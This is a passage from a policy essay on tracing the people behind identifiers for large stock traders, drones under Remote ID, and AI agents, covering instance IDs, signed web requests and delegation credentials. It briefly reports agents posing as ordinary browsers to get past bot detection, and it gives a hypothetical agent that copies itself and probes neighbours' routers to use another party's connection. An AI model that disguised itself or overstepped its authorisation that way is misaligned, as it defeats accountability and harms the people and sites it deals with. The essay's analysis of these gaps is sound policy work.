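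The FAA's 2019 proposal was closer to the SEC's system. It would have required drones to broadcast their data and also send it over the internet to a service provider. The provider would have held a copy of each flight's messages, much as a broker holds records of trades. The FAA dropped the internet requirement and kept only the broadcast after strong public opposition and because of technical problems it said it hadn't foreseen.

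This made Remote ID cheaper and let it work without mobile coverage, but the messages are now lost unless somebody receives and stores them. If a drone hits a window and no receiver was nearby, an investigator who arrives an hour later will have no Remote ID record of the flight.

A receiver's range depends on its surroundings. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the sensors for the ASSURE study, estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in cities and suburbs and 7 in the countryside. A sensor with a range of 7 nautical miles covers about 200 square miles, so the 166 sensors used in the follow-up study would cover only about 1% of the contiguous United States, even if they all had that range and their coverage didn't overlap.

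Remote identification signals can drop out well short of the range manufacturers advertise. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* reports this result from flight tests of several add-on modules on the market, and it also found that updates became less regular in flight. Modules transmitting near the minimum power performed noticeably worse than stronger ones, yet all of them met the industry standard. A pilot can therefore comply with the rule and still be out of range of a receiver that should pick up the signal.

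The receiver must also cover the frequency the drone broadcasts on. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) tested a handheld receiver for several months at drone events and around Arizona. It picked up drones from many manufacturers but missed those made by the American company Skydio, which broadcast in the 5.8 GHz band.

Private companies are filling some of the gaps. Wylie (2026), in *Airspace Security Enhanced With Remote ID Drone Detection & Operator Tracking*, reports that Virtower has added Remote ID reception to its sensors at more than 500 airports. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, another company, SkySafe, plans to build a national network by selling $949 sensors to the public, with buyers earning digital tokens for the data they collect. Police training has also improved. GAO closed its recommendation that the FAA develop Remote ID resources for local police after the FAA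 sent it documentation in April 2026. These efforts don't give the FAA a complete archive of broadcasts, so an investigator's ability to recover a past flight depends largely on who had a receiver nearby.

### A message anyone could have sent

Remote ID messages don't have to include proof of which drone sent them, so a receiver can't verify that a message came from the drone whose serial number it carries. Someone with a suitable transmitter could copy a serial number from an earlier flight and broadcast it from somewhere else with an invented position.

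A false message could send police to the wrong place, or to the innocent owner of the copied number, who would be in the same position as Karen, the 84-year-old in Lin's example whose computer was hijacked. An owner whose drone did fly over a prison can also claim that somebody else used its number, so investigators need other evidence that the drone was there, such as video, radar or the drone's own flight log. Brokers' records are harder to fake this way, because a trader would need access to someone else's account.

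*TBRD* proposes using an existing method called TESLA. With each message, the drone sends a code computed with a secret key. It broadcasts the key shortly afterwards, and the receiver uses it to check the code on the saved message. Nobody can then use the key to forge messages, because receivers reject new messages whose codes were made with a key that is already public. The researchers built a working version over Wi-Fi, and an existing Android app for Remote ID could receive its messages.

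This would work only if receivers had a trustworthy way to learn which keys belong to which drone. Even then, a drone with a valid key could report the wrong coordinates. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) addresses this separate problem by checking the claimed position against the strength of the received signal. In open air, a receiver twice as far from a transmitter gets about a quarter of the power. If two receivers pick up equally strong signals from a drone that claims to be much closer to one of them, the claim is suspicious. Buildings, weather and the angle of the antenna all disturb the signal, which makes this method much less reliable in a city.

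### How many drones broadcast correctly?

No published study appears to have measured the share of drones in flight that broadcast valid Remote ID. The largest studies can't measure it because they use Remote ID receivers, which detect only drones that are broadcasting.

The first ASSURE study placed sensors near airports and other aviation sites, mainly in Indiana and in Daytona Beach, Florida. Much of its analysis covers 5,171 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. The follow-up had sensors at 64 locations and collected data through November 2025. According to DroneXL (2026), the Chinese manufacturer DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected in the follow-up, and Skydio made slightly more than 1%. If the follow-up's sensors had the same blind spot as the handheld receiver, Skydio's true share would be higher. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a summary of the follow-up's first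 year, mentions problems with data quality.

The most common model in the follow-up was DJI's Mini 4 Pro, at 19% of detected drones. With its standard battery, it is just under the weight limit for registration, so purely recreational owners don't have to register it. A receiver can therefore pick up a valid serial number that isn't linked to any registration.

The first ASSURE study reports that in April 2025, 50% of the 415,095 commercial registrations and 31% of the 456,169 recreational ones included Remote ID equipment. These percentages describe the FAA's records and are not compliance rates. An owner may have a working transmitter but never have updated the registration, or may have registered a drone that has gone unused for years. A drone with Remote ID on file may also be flying with a broken transmitter.

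A check of registration records by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, has the same limitation. It found that 4,612 aircraft from DJI and three other manufacturers, or 62% of those it examined, appeared not to comply. That implies it examined about 7,500 aircraft, far too few to include all of DJI's small drones, so the result can't be applied to drones in general.

The closest thing to a field measurement of valid broadcasts covers one small manufacturer, Parrot. In early 2024, SkySafe examined 30 days of data from its national sensor network and found that 43% of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID used identifiers in the wrong format. Older Parrot drones followed a French standard, so the errors came from the drones' design, not from owners trying to hide. The check left out Parrot drones that broadcast nothing, and it took place before full enforcement began. SkySafe sells drone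 tracking, so it has an interest in showing that compliance is poor.

SkySafe tested products from seven manufacturers at about the same time. *Drone Manufacturers Tested for Remote ID Compliance* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2024) reports that it found minor issues with DJI's drones and major flaws in Autel's. An EXO drone sold as having built-in Remote ID didn't transmit it. A buyer could have registered that drone and flown it in good faith without transmitting any identifier for an investigator to trace. These results may be out of date, since manufacturers have had more than two years to fix their products.

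To measure compliance properly, researchers would have to detect drones by other means, such as radar or cameras, and check how many they could also identify by Remote ID. Their receivers would have to be close enough to rule out a weak signal when no broadcast was received. They would also have to allow for drones that can legally fly without broadcasting, such as light recreational models and those in exempt areas. Until someone does this, any value of p2 for drones is a guess.

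The table compares how each identifier gets into a record.

| Identifier | Who attaches it | Who checks it | Who stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTID | The broker, using the number the trader supplies | The broker looks for large customers without one, but need not verify the number | The broker, for at least three years |
| EU person or algorithm code | The investment firm | The firm is responsible for accuracy; regulators can question it later | The trading venue |
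| Remote ID, built in | The drone | The drone tests its equipment before takeoff; nobody has to verify the messages | Anyone in range who records the signal |
| Remote ID, add-on module | The module, which the owner attaches to a drone | Nobody has to verify the messages | Anyone in range who records the signal |

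## How an AI agent could carry an identifier

An AI agent acts by sending requests, messages in which it asks a website or online service to show a page, send a text or accept an order. It has no broker to label its orders, as a large trader does, and no radio to broadcast its position, as a drone does. Each request comes from a network address and usually includes a line of text naming the software that sent it. The sender writes that line, so a program can put any name there, including the name of an ordinary web browser or of another company's agent. A useful identifier would have to be harder to fake, and its designers would first have to decide what counts as a single agent.

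### What counts as one agent

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented household in 2030. A resident accepts an AI app's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself, queries another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the route, and nobody admits to running it.

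An identifier can be ambiguous for an AI agent in ways it rarely is for a stock trader or a drone. Unlike a drone, an agent can be copied in seconds, and any identifier stored in its files is copied too. The two copies may then receive different instructions and behave differently under the same identifier. An operator can also swap the underlying model, rewrite the agent's standing instructions or add to its memory until little remains of the software that first received the identifier. Tying the identifier to hardware doesn't solve the problem, because a single conversation can run on chips in several data centers. An agent can also pass work to agents run by other companies, whose logs its own operator can't see.

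Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. This is narrower than an identifier for the whole model, which would cover millions of unrelated users, or one for the user's account, which would cover everything that user's agents do.

### IDs for instances

Each ID would refer to an instance, which is roughly one chat session, made up of a user and one history of interaction. Two sessions on the same model can behave very differently because the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. A separate ID for each session lets an investigator ask about the one that caused the trouble.

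The ID has two parts. The first is the identifier itself, made up of a code for the AI system and a code for the instance. The second is a set of attributes, meaning any information that might help someone who deals with the instance or investigates it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three attributes:

- the system's published documentation
- a database of incidents involving the system
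- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created

The list does not include the user's name. Chan and colleagues think it may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent controls critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. In most cases, then, the ID would lead to the deployer, the organization that runs the AI system for its users. The deployer would issue the IDs and could match each one to a customer account.

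Chan and colleagues also suggest that opening a new chat should create a new ID, while reopening a saved one should keep the old ID. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original. A model that a customer has retrained would get a new system code.

Users have little reason to want an ID for their agents, so the demand would have to come from governments and the businesses that agents deal with. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Online services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send, and large companies could avoid dealing with such agents. Chan and colleagues cite encrypted web connections as a precedent. These became normal without a central authority forcing websites to adopt them, partly because browsers warned users about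 sites that hadn't. Chan and colleagues would focus the demand for IDs on services with direct effects in the world, such as payments and ways of contacting people.

In one of their scenarios, links between instances help the police trace a scam. A user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates helpers through several deployers. The phone company stores each helper's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find them anyway by tracing network addresses, so the IDs may only save time. In the earlier formula, F is already fairly high in this case.

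The links are also easy to break. A user can copy the contents of one session into a new one by hand, and the deployer cannot easily connect the two. A user can also combine agents from two deployers in a program on a home computer, and neither deployer can see that program.

### API keys, OAuth tokens and network addresses

Online services already have ways to tell one piece of software from another. Each does part of what an agent ID would do.

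An API key is a secret code that a service gives a customer, whose software sends it with every request. The key identifies the customer's account only at that service. If a malfunctioning agent floods five discussion forums, each forum can cancel the key it issued, but the forums can't tell from the keys that one agent was behind all five floods, and the agent can move on to a sixth forum.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The service issues a token that limits what the app can do and for how long, and the service can cancel it. A calendar token might let an agent read appointments but not delete them. This is close to a delegation credential, since it records that a certain user approved a certain app. But the usual kind of token works for whoever holds it. If an agent passes a token that allows deletion to three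 helpers, the service can't tell which of them deleted an appointment, or whether a thief did. Theft is a serious enough problem that in September NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting such tokens.

Every request comes with a network address, so nothing has to be arranged in advance. However, an agent on a rented server uses an address that belongs to the cloud company. A large provider can obtain its own range of addresses and publish the list, so that websites can check whether a request came from it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes this as expensive, slow and reliant on specialist knowledge. An agent on a home computer shows the household's address. That may lead to a subscriber, but the subscriber could be the victim of a hijacking, like Karen in Lin's example.

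### Thin identity and the algorithmic corporation

All of these methods identify an account, a machine or a session. Arbel and colleagues start with the human instead. Their "thin" identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, someone who could answer for it. They compare it to the checks that banks make on new customers.

They contrast this with "thick" identity, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Thick identity is meant to let the law penalize an AI agent directly, for example by taking money it controls. They argue that this will be necessary because even a careful owner can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If courts could punish only Walmart, the law couldn't directly deter the person best placed to prevent the crime.

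Thick identity depends on whether an AI agent would respond to a fine the way an employee might, which is disputed. A register meant to lead investigators to a responsible person needs only thin identity, which doesn't depend on that question, although the legal structure that Arbel and colleagues propose is meant to provide both.

The proposed structure is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a national registry would list each A-corp with the codes needed to check its digital signature. The law would treat every action carrying that signature as the A-corp's own, whichever copy or helper performed it. In the household story, investigators would look up whose signature approved the route, without having to decide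 how many agents there were.

This resembles the SEC's approach to trading firms and has a similar weakness at the fourth link, because an A-corp's owner may not be the person who instructed the agents or could have stopped them.

Identifying the owner also doesn't guarantee that the victim will be compensated. Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than the money invested. If someone put $500 into an A-corp and its agents caused $50,000 of damage, the victim would learn the owner's name but might recover only $500. A court could make the owner pay more if, for instance, it found that the owner had deliberately underfunded the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues choose limited liability partly to encourage people to register, and say the law could make owners pay more if that proves necessary.

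They don't expect enough people to register voluntarily, so they would eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to present an A-corp's credentials, and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

### Signing a web request

Checking credentials in this way depends on digital signatures. The signer has a pair of codes: a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. In Meunier and Major's draft, a signed request works as follows:

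1. The agent's provider publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs parts of its request with the private key. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and the web address where the public key can be found.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log the request under the provider's web address and can limit or block later requests from the same provider.

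A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. According to the draft, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. A provider with a bad reputation can abandon its web address and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognize them. To protect privacy, they also advise against tying a key to an individual. A signature made this way leads to an organization or a named service, and an investigator has to ask there to identify a person.

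How much a signature proves also depends on which parts of a request it covers. At minimum, it covers the name of the website but not the page or the contents of the message. Anyone who captures such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A careful provider can also cover the page. To cover the contents, such as the items in an order, the provider has to add an optional digest, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they do.

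### Delegating authority

Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their draft. A website that receives a signed request therefore knows which provider sent it but not whether a customer asked for it. A delegation credential would fill this gap. Arbel and colleagues describe tokens that work roughly like this:

1. A user or company signs a statement with its main key. The statement says that the holder of another key may do certain things, up to a limit and until a set date.
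2. The agent that holds the other key sends the statement along with its request, and signs the request with that key.
3. The service checks both signatures. It also checks that the request is within the limits and that nobody has canceled the statement.
4. If the agent needs help, it signs a narrower statement for a second agent. A service that deals with the second agent checks the whole chain back to the main key.

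In the household example, one copy of the agent could inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. The bank or shop would only check that the credential allowed the action, and wouldn't need to know whether the copies were "the same" agent.

### A wrong order

Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent run by Basket, an invented company, to buy ten packs of letter-size paper for her office by Friday. She signs a statement allowing the agent to spend up to $100 on office supplies. Basket's agent hires a second agent, run by another invented company, Bulkline, and signs a statement passing on Ana's limits. Bulkline's agent orders ten packs of legal-size paper from a store for $80. The paper doesn't fit Ana's printer, and the store won't take it back.

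The order passed all of the store's checks. If Bulkline's agent had ordered a hundred packs for $800, the store would have refused because the order exceeded Ana's limit. But the credentials don't include the size of paper she wanted.

| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's statement for Basket's agent | The holder of Ana's key allowed up to $100 of office supplies by Friday | That the holder was Ana, or what size of paper she asked for |
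| The statement for Bulkline's agent | The holder of Basket's key passed on that authority | That Basket's agent described the job correctly, or that Ana agreed to a second agent |
| Bulkline's signature on the web request | The holder of a key on Bulkline's website contacted the store | That the request was for legal-size paper, unless the signature covers a digest of the order |

The signatures lead an investigator to Ana, Basket and Bulkline, which is much better than a log of anonymous requests. To find out which of them made the mistake, the investigator needs the messages between them. If Basket's agent asked for letter-size paper, Bulkline made the mistake. If it asked only for "paper", the mistake was Basket's, or Ana's if that was all she typed. Basket and Bulkline keep separate logs, and each has a reason to blame the other. The optional digest would help, because without it Bulkline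 could also claim that the store had recorded the order incorrectly.

#### If someone steals a key

The consequences depend on which key is stolen. A thief who has Bulkline's key for signing web requests can pose as Bulkline on any website that accepts its signature. Bulkline can delete the public key from its own website, but the draft provides no way to warn other sites. They will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their saved copies of the public key, which could take a day in one of the draft's examples. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each purpose. If Bulkline uses a different key to spend customers' money, the thief can't buy anything on Ana's behalf.

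A thief who takes the spending key and a copy of its accompanying statement could spend whatever remains of Ana's $100, but only until Friday or until somebody cancels the statement.

Ana's main key is the most dangerous one to lose. A thief who has it can sign new statements with any limit, and every check will succeed. Investigators who follow the record will then reach Ana, even though she did nothing. The A-corp proposal could make this worse, because the law would treat any action carrying an A-corp's signature as the A-corp's own, and Arbel and colleagues don't spell out an exception for stolen keys. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users, and say that investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

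#### If the second agent is unregistered

Now suppose that the law requires providers to register and Bulkline hasn't. The signatures still work, because they don't depend on a government register. A store that requires registration will reject Bulkline's agent, so the wrong order never happens. If a store accepts unregistered providers, its record will correctly identify Ana and Basket but give only a web address for Bulkline, which might not name any company.

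The investigator would then have to ask Basket whom it hired. Basket may have a contract or a payment record. But if its agent picked Bulkline's agent from an online marketplace and paid a few cents for the job, Basket may know little more than the store does, and the investigator may never find the party that made the mistake. Holding Basket responsible for any unregistered agent it hires would give it a reason to check registration first. Arbel and colleagues propose shared liability for businesses that don't check credentials, and this rule would extend that liability to Basket.

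Bulkline's agent could also skip the credentials and log in to the store with Ana's password. In that case the store's records would show only Ana.

### Standards in late 2026

The general method for signing web messages is already an internet standard, but its application to agents is not. In September 2026, Meunier and Major's proposal first appeared as an official working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. This version will expire in March 2027 unless someone updates it. A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a standard format for an agent's provider to publish its identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. Providers would write these descriptions themselves, so the format makes an operator easier to find only if the operator is truthful.

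In the US government, the work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) opened the subject for discussion. (The NCCoE is NIST's center for practical cybersecurity.) The paper asked organizations how they use agents and which standards they apply, with questions on identification, authorization and auditing. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference talk in November, it drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was planning a project to demonstrate the technology. The center's own project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was more cautious in mid-November. It described the project as "potential" and was still collecting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

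NIST describes many of the problems that respondents raised as the same issues that have troubled identity systems for decades, and advises organizations to build on existing standards. That advice makes sense for a company managing its own agents, because it already knows who its employees are and can issue every credential itself. Identifying a stranger's agent is harder, since both sides need to trust the same register or the same issuers. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity even among themselves, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

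### How many agents identify themselves

The best available survey is Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, web-browsing agents and tools for automating office work, using public information and correspondence with the developers up to December 31, 2025. They found that:

- 7 of the 30 published both a stable name for their requests and the network addresses they came from, so that websites could check them
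- 6 used a name resembling that of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which makes them look like human visitors
- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI
- 1, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests

Fewer than a quarter of these agents gave websites a reliable way to recognize them, and only one used the method the IETF is now working on.

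These figures describe what developers had documented. Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI even though their developers hadn't documented it. The index also counts products rather than traffic. Websites could recognize far more or far less than a quarter of agent traffic, depending on what share of requests the seven identifiable agents sent. The sample leaves out small and home-built agents, which may be less likely to identify themselves. The figures are also almost a year old, and the market changes quickly.

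### Agents without a deployer

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open AI model and run an agent on it. No deployer is involved to issue an ID, so a user who wants to stay hidden can do without one. This is a serious objection to agent IDs. The usual reply is that websites and payment services can refuse agents that don't have an ID.

The objection is right about some operators. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use, which publishes its agent framework as open source, advertises that its agent gets past bot detection and browses "like a human". But many people who run their own agents have nothing to hide, and for them the obstacle is getting a credible ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to get certificates for encrypted connections. Signed requests would also help, because a hobbyist would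 need only a web address and a key, not a range of network addresses. No study seems to have measured how many people running their own agents would use such a service.

One study has partly tested the reply and found that many websites already refuse agents. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited thousands of the most popular websites with the same software under 15 different names and kept the results for 4,705 sites. Of these sites, 21% refused the software when it used the name of ChatGPT's web-browsing agent, compared with 0.5% when it used the name of the Firefox browser. Two companies that handle traffic for other websites, Cloudflare and Akamai, served about half of the sites but accounted for three quarters of the refusals. If a few such companies began to demand IDs, much of the web would too.

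But these refusals were of software that identified itself as an agent. On the university network where Chen and colleagues did most of their testing, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome. On a home connection, 69% disappeared. An operator who ignores IDs and claims to be a browser therefore gets into more sites than an honest one, but the reply depends on the opposite being true.

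Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's web-reading tool to fetch 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real tool used the same name but connected from an address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages, and websites blocked it on only 2%. Most of the remaining failures were pages that the tool declined to fetch. Websites seem to object mainly to an identity they can't verify, so a verifiable ID would probably be worth having. However, the test covers only one company's tool and doesn't show that signatures would work as well as published addresses.

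Most websites can't refuse every visitor without an ID, because human visitors don't have agent IDs either. As Meunier and Major point out, most requests carry no signature, and a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a program. A website would first have to detect that a visitor is automated. Some sites try to do this, and in the same study, about 10% of sites refused a program that called itself Chrome but wasn't a complete browser. An agent that controls a real browser on a home computer would be much harder to detect.

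Refusal is more practical for actions where people already have to identify themselves, such as opening a bank account or getting a phone line. A bank could require every customer to show either a verified human identity or an agent credential linked to one, so it wouldn't need to guess whether a customer was an agent. Chen and colleagues left out login and shopping-cart pages, so their results can't show how well this would work. The requirement also wouldn't stop an agent that attacks a company's servers, because that agent doesn't ask for an account.

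## Who can look up the name behind an identifier

How quickly a lookup must produce a name depends on its purpose. An officer standing under a drone may have half an hour before the pilot packs up, while an investigator reconstructing a market crash can wait days. The same register can therefore have a high p3 for one purpose and a p3 near zero for another. Who is asking also matters, because most registers release names only to certain officials.

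### An LTID leads to a confidential form

The SEC can match an LTID to a name in its own files because it issued the number in response to the trader's Form 13H. Almost nobody else can, because section 13(h) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC refuse to disclose what large traders report, even in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The SEC can't withhold this information from Congress, however, and it may share it with other federal agencies or with a court hearing a case that the government brought. These exceptions don't cover private plaintiffs, such as a pension fund suing over a burst of selling.

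The secrecy protects trading strategies. A rival who matched LTIDs to trades could work out what a fund was buying and trade ahead of it.

The form gives the SEC the firm's name but not its trades. To get those, the SEC sends brokers a blue sheet request, and for large traders it can have the data by the next business day. Blue sheets also work for customers who have no LTID. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the broker must supply such a customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. But blue sheets cover only completed trades, so someone who places large orders to move a price and cancels them before they execute leaves almost no record there.

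### The Consolidated Audit Trail and its missing names

Canceled orders appear in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US stocks and listed options. The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to create it in 2012, and they finished in July 2024. The CAT tracks each order from the first broker through every rerouting, change, cancellation and trade, and it recorded 154 trillion of these events in 2024.

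CAT recognizes customers without storing their Social Security numbers:

1. The broker puts the customer's Social Security or tax number through a one-way formula and sends CAT only the result.
2. A separate part of CAT converts that result into a customer code. The same number produces the same code whichever broker sends it.
3. CAT attaches the customer code to the customer's orders, alongside each broker's own code for the account.

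A regulator can therefore see that orders at four brokers came from one customer. Until 2025 it could usually see the customer's name as well, but the exchanges and the SEC have since removed the names in stages.

| Date | What brokers no longer had to report | Customers covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security and tax numbers, full dates of birth, account numbers | Individuals |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses, years of birth | Individuals with a US Social Security or tax number |
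| January 2026 | Names, addresses, years of birth, employer identification numbers | Everyone, including foreigners and companies |

The 2025 change was optional for brokers. The 2026 change removes the fields from the system and provides for deleting the details already stored. LTIDs stayed in CAT throughout.

#### The case for removing them

The main reason for each step was the risk of a data breach. In 2020 the concern was that Social Security numbers would make CAT a target for identity thieves. By 2025 the SEC thought even the remaining details were dangerous. *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (Markets Media, 2025) explains that a thief could use a name, address and year of birth to impersonate a customer or a broker and get into an account. SIFMA (2025), a trade group for brokers, welcomed the change and said it had been raising such concerns for a decade.

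The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) sets out the arguments for going beyond an exemption limited to individuals. Company records in CAT often contained individuals' names and birth dates, which that exemption left in place. The exchanges also expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year, about 5% of CAT's 2026 budget.

Another objection is to surveillance itself, and better data security wouldn't answer it. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, wants people to be able to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Removing names only partly achieves this. SIFMA pointed out to the SEC that once a regulator learns who is behind a customer code, it can follow all of that person's trading from then on, whatever its original reason for asking.

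Anyone who knows the one-way formula behind the codes can also work backward to the Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, so they can run every one through the formula and list the results in a table. The Financial Information Forum, another industry group, raised this with the SEC and asked CAT to stop keeping the intermediate results. The exchanges replied that CAT holds those results in an isolated system that very few staff can enter, and that without them it couldn't tell whether a customer already had a code.

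#### The reply from enforcement

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the 2026 change. It told the SEC that investigators would be slower to spot manipulation and identify the people behind it. It also said hackers could still steal the same details from banks and brokers. CAT LLC (2025), the company the exchanges use to run the database, answered that regulators could still follow a customer across markets and get the name from a broker.

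Suppose an investigator sees a suspicious pattern of canceled orders under one customer code. CAT shows which brokers hold accounts under that code. The investigator gives one of them the account code and asks for the customer's name. One broker is normally enough, since the others should give the same answer.

The SEC accepts that this is worse for investigators in several ways. They can no longer search CAT by name or address, and some inquiries may become impractical. A foreign customer who shows a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another may end up with two codes, and an investigator who knows one can't use it to find the other. The SEC says this could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect US markets. A regulator that sends a request to a broker also reveals whom it is interested in.

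SEC staff say the difference in speed can be "material" but generally doesn't materially impede investigations. The exchanges and FINRA say much the same. They all use the data, so their view deserves weight, although the exchanges also save money from the change. Nobody seems to have published the delay in days, a figure that would make the claim easier to judge.

The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that, since the February 2025 exemption, exchanges had gone back to using blue sheets to get customers' names. According to the Financial Information Forum, blue sheets contain Social Security numbers in plain text. Intercepting a blue sheet response would give a thief details of far fewer people than CAT once held, but those details would be more useful.

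#### LTIDs after the names went

The SEC loses much less when the customer is a large trader, because it can take the LTID from CAT, open the Form 13H and read the firm's name without asking anyone. For other companies, the next best identifier in CAT is the legal entity identifier, which anyone can look up in a free global database. But fewer than 1% of the 4.2 million US companies and other legal entities in CAT have one, compared with about a quarter of the 144,000 foreign entities.

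The Financial Information Forum asked the SEC to drop LTIDs from CAT, arguing that customer codes already track a trader's activity. The SEC left the question open but kept LTIDs for now, because they could help identify companies whose names are no longer in CAT. That decision seems right, because a customer code shows that the same customer placed two orders, but an LTID also lets the SEC identify the customer.

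In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would send the SEC substantially the same trade data as now, so the names would probably stay out of CAT. Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

### What police could find out about a drone in 2024

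The June 2024 GAO study of Remote ID describes a lookup that was too slow for its main users. GAO interviewed federal officials and 23 outside groups: five local police forces (including New York's and Houston's), two tribal and state bodies, and 16 companies and associations, some of which sell drone detection equipment. It chose the groups partly for their work on FAA committees and warned against generalizing from them. They probably knew more about drones than the average police department.

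One local police force thought Remote ID could help but didn't know how to use it. A large city's police department had expected to look up drone owners directly once the rule took effect, but found that it couldn't.

An officer who had captured an identifier had to send it to one of the FAA's law enforcement assistance agents, who checked the register. In January 2024 the whole country had 25 of these agents, who also worked on drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, about 80 times the length of a 35-minute flight. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that relying on the agents would significantly delay a response. For catching a pilot in the act, p3 was close to zero, though a reply within 48 hours could be quick enough for a detective investigating a prison drop from the previous week.

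Part of the obstacle was legal, because until September 2023 the FAA's privacy notice for its aviation records allowed routine sharing with police only when the FAA itself was pursuing a violation. The FAA then widened the notice to cover any violation of law that the requesting agency is responsible for investigating.

GAO recommended that the FAA teach local police to use Remote ID, make a plan for its lookup interface, and work out how to provide live drone data over a network. It also recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) make a plan for the app officers would use to access the interface.

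### DiSCVR and who can use it

The FAA's interface now exists and is called DiSCVR (Drone Information for Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting). *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight* (McNabb, 2026) explains that it searches drone registrations and permissions to fly in controlled airspace together. The permissions may often matter more, because an officer outside a stadium who learns that the drone overhead has permission to be there may not need the owner's name.

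It is unclear who has access to the FAA's drone records. McNabb writes that authorized federal, state, local, tribal and territorial users may get access through approved channels, but GAO describes an agreement that covers only the agencies within DHS. The Department of Justice opted out, so it had no direct access as of January 2026. The department includes the FBI, which local police may call about a suspicious drone.

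At a conference in Virginia in March 2026, the FAA showed local police an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. Local officers may therefore be able to access the records through an application even though their departments have no agreement of their own. It is unclear how many officers can do this.

Two of GAO's four recommendations are still open. DHS expected to finish its work on the app in April 2025, then changed the date to August 2025. GAO asked again in January 2026 and was still waiting for an update. The FAA says its coming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight will address live network data.

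#### What the neighbors can see

The FAA doesn't let the public search its drone register because it wants to protect owners. But anyone with a suitable phone can receive a Remote ID broadcast, which includes the pilot's position. A homeowner annoyed by a drone can't look up the pilot's name but can find and confront the pilot. Someone flying alone may reasonably worry more about being confronted than about being named.

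In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a drone racer argued that the FAA's Remote ID rule amounted to warrantless tracking. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, holding that pilots generally can't expect their location to be private during a flight in the open air. The FAA's case was stronger because the name behind a drone's identifier stays in a separate, restricted database.

### Four ways to find an agent's operator

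AI agents do not yet have a settled system for looking up the name behind an ID. Suppose an unknown agent sends 40,000 requests overnight to a small clinic's booking site and crashes it. The requests carry a valid agent ID. The clinic could trace the ID to a name in four ways.

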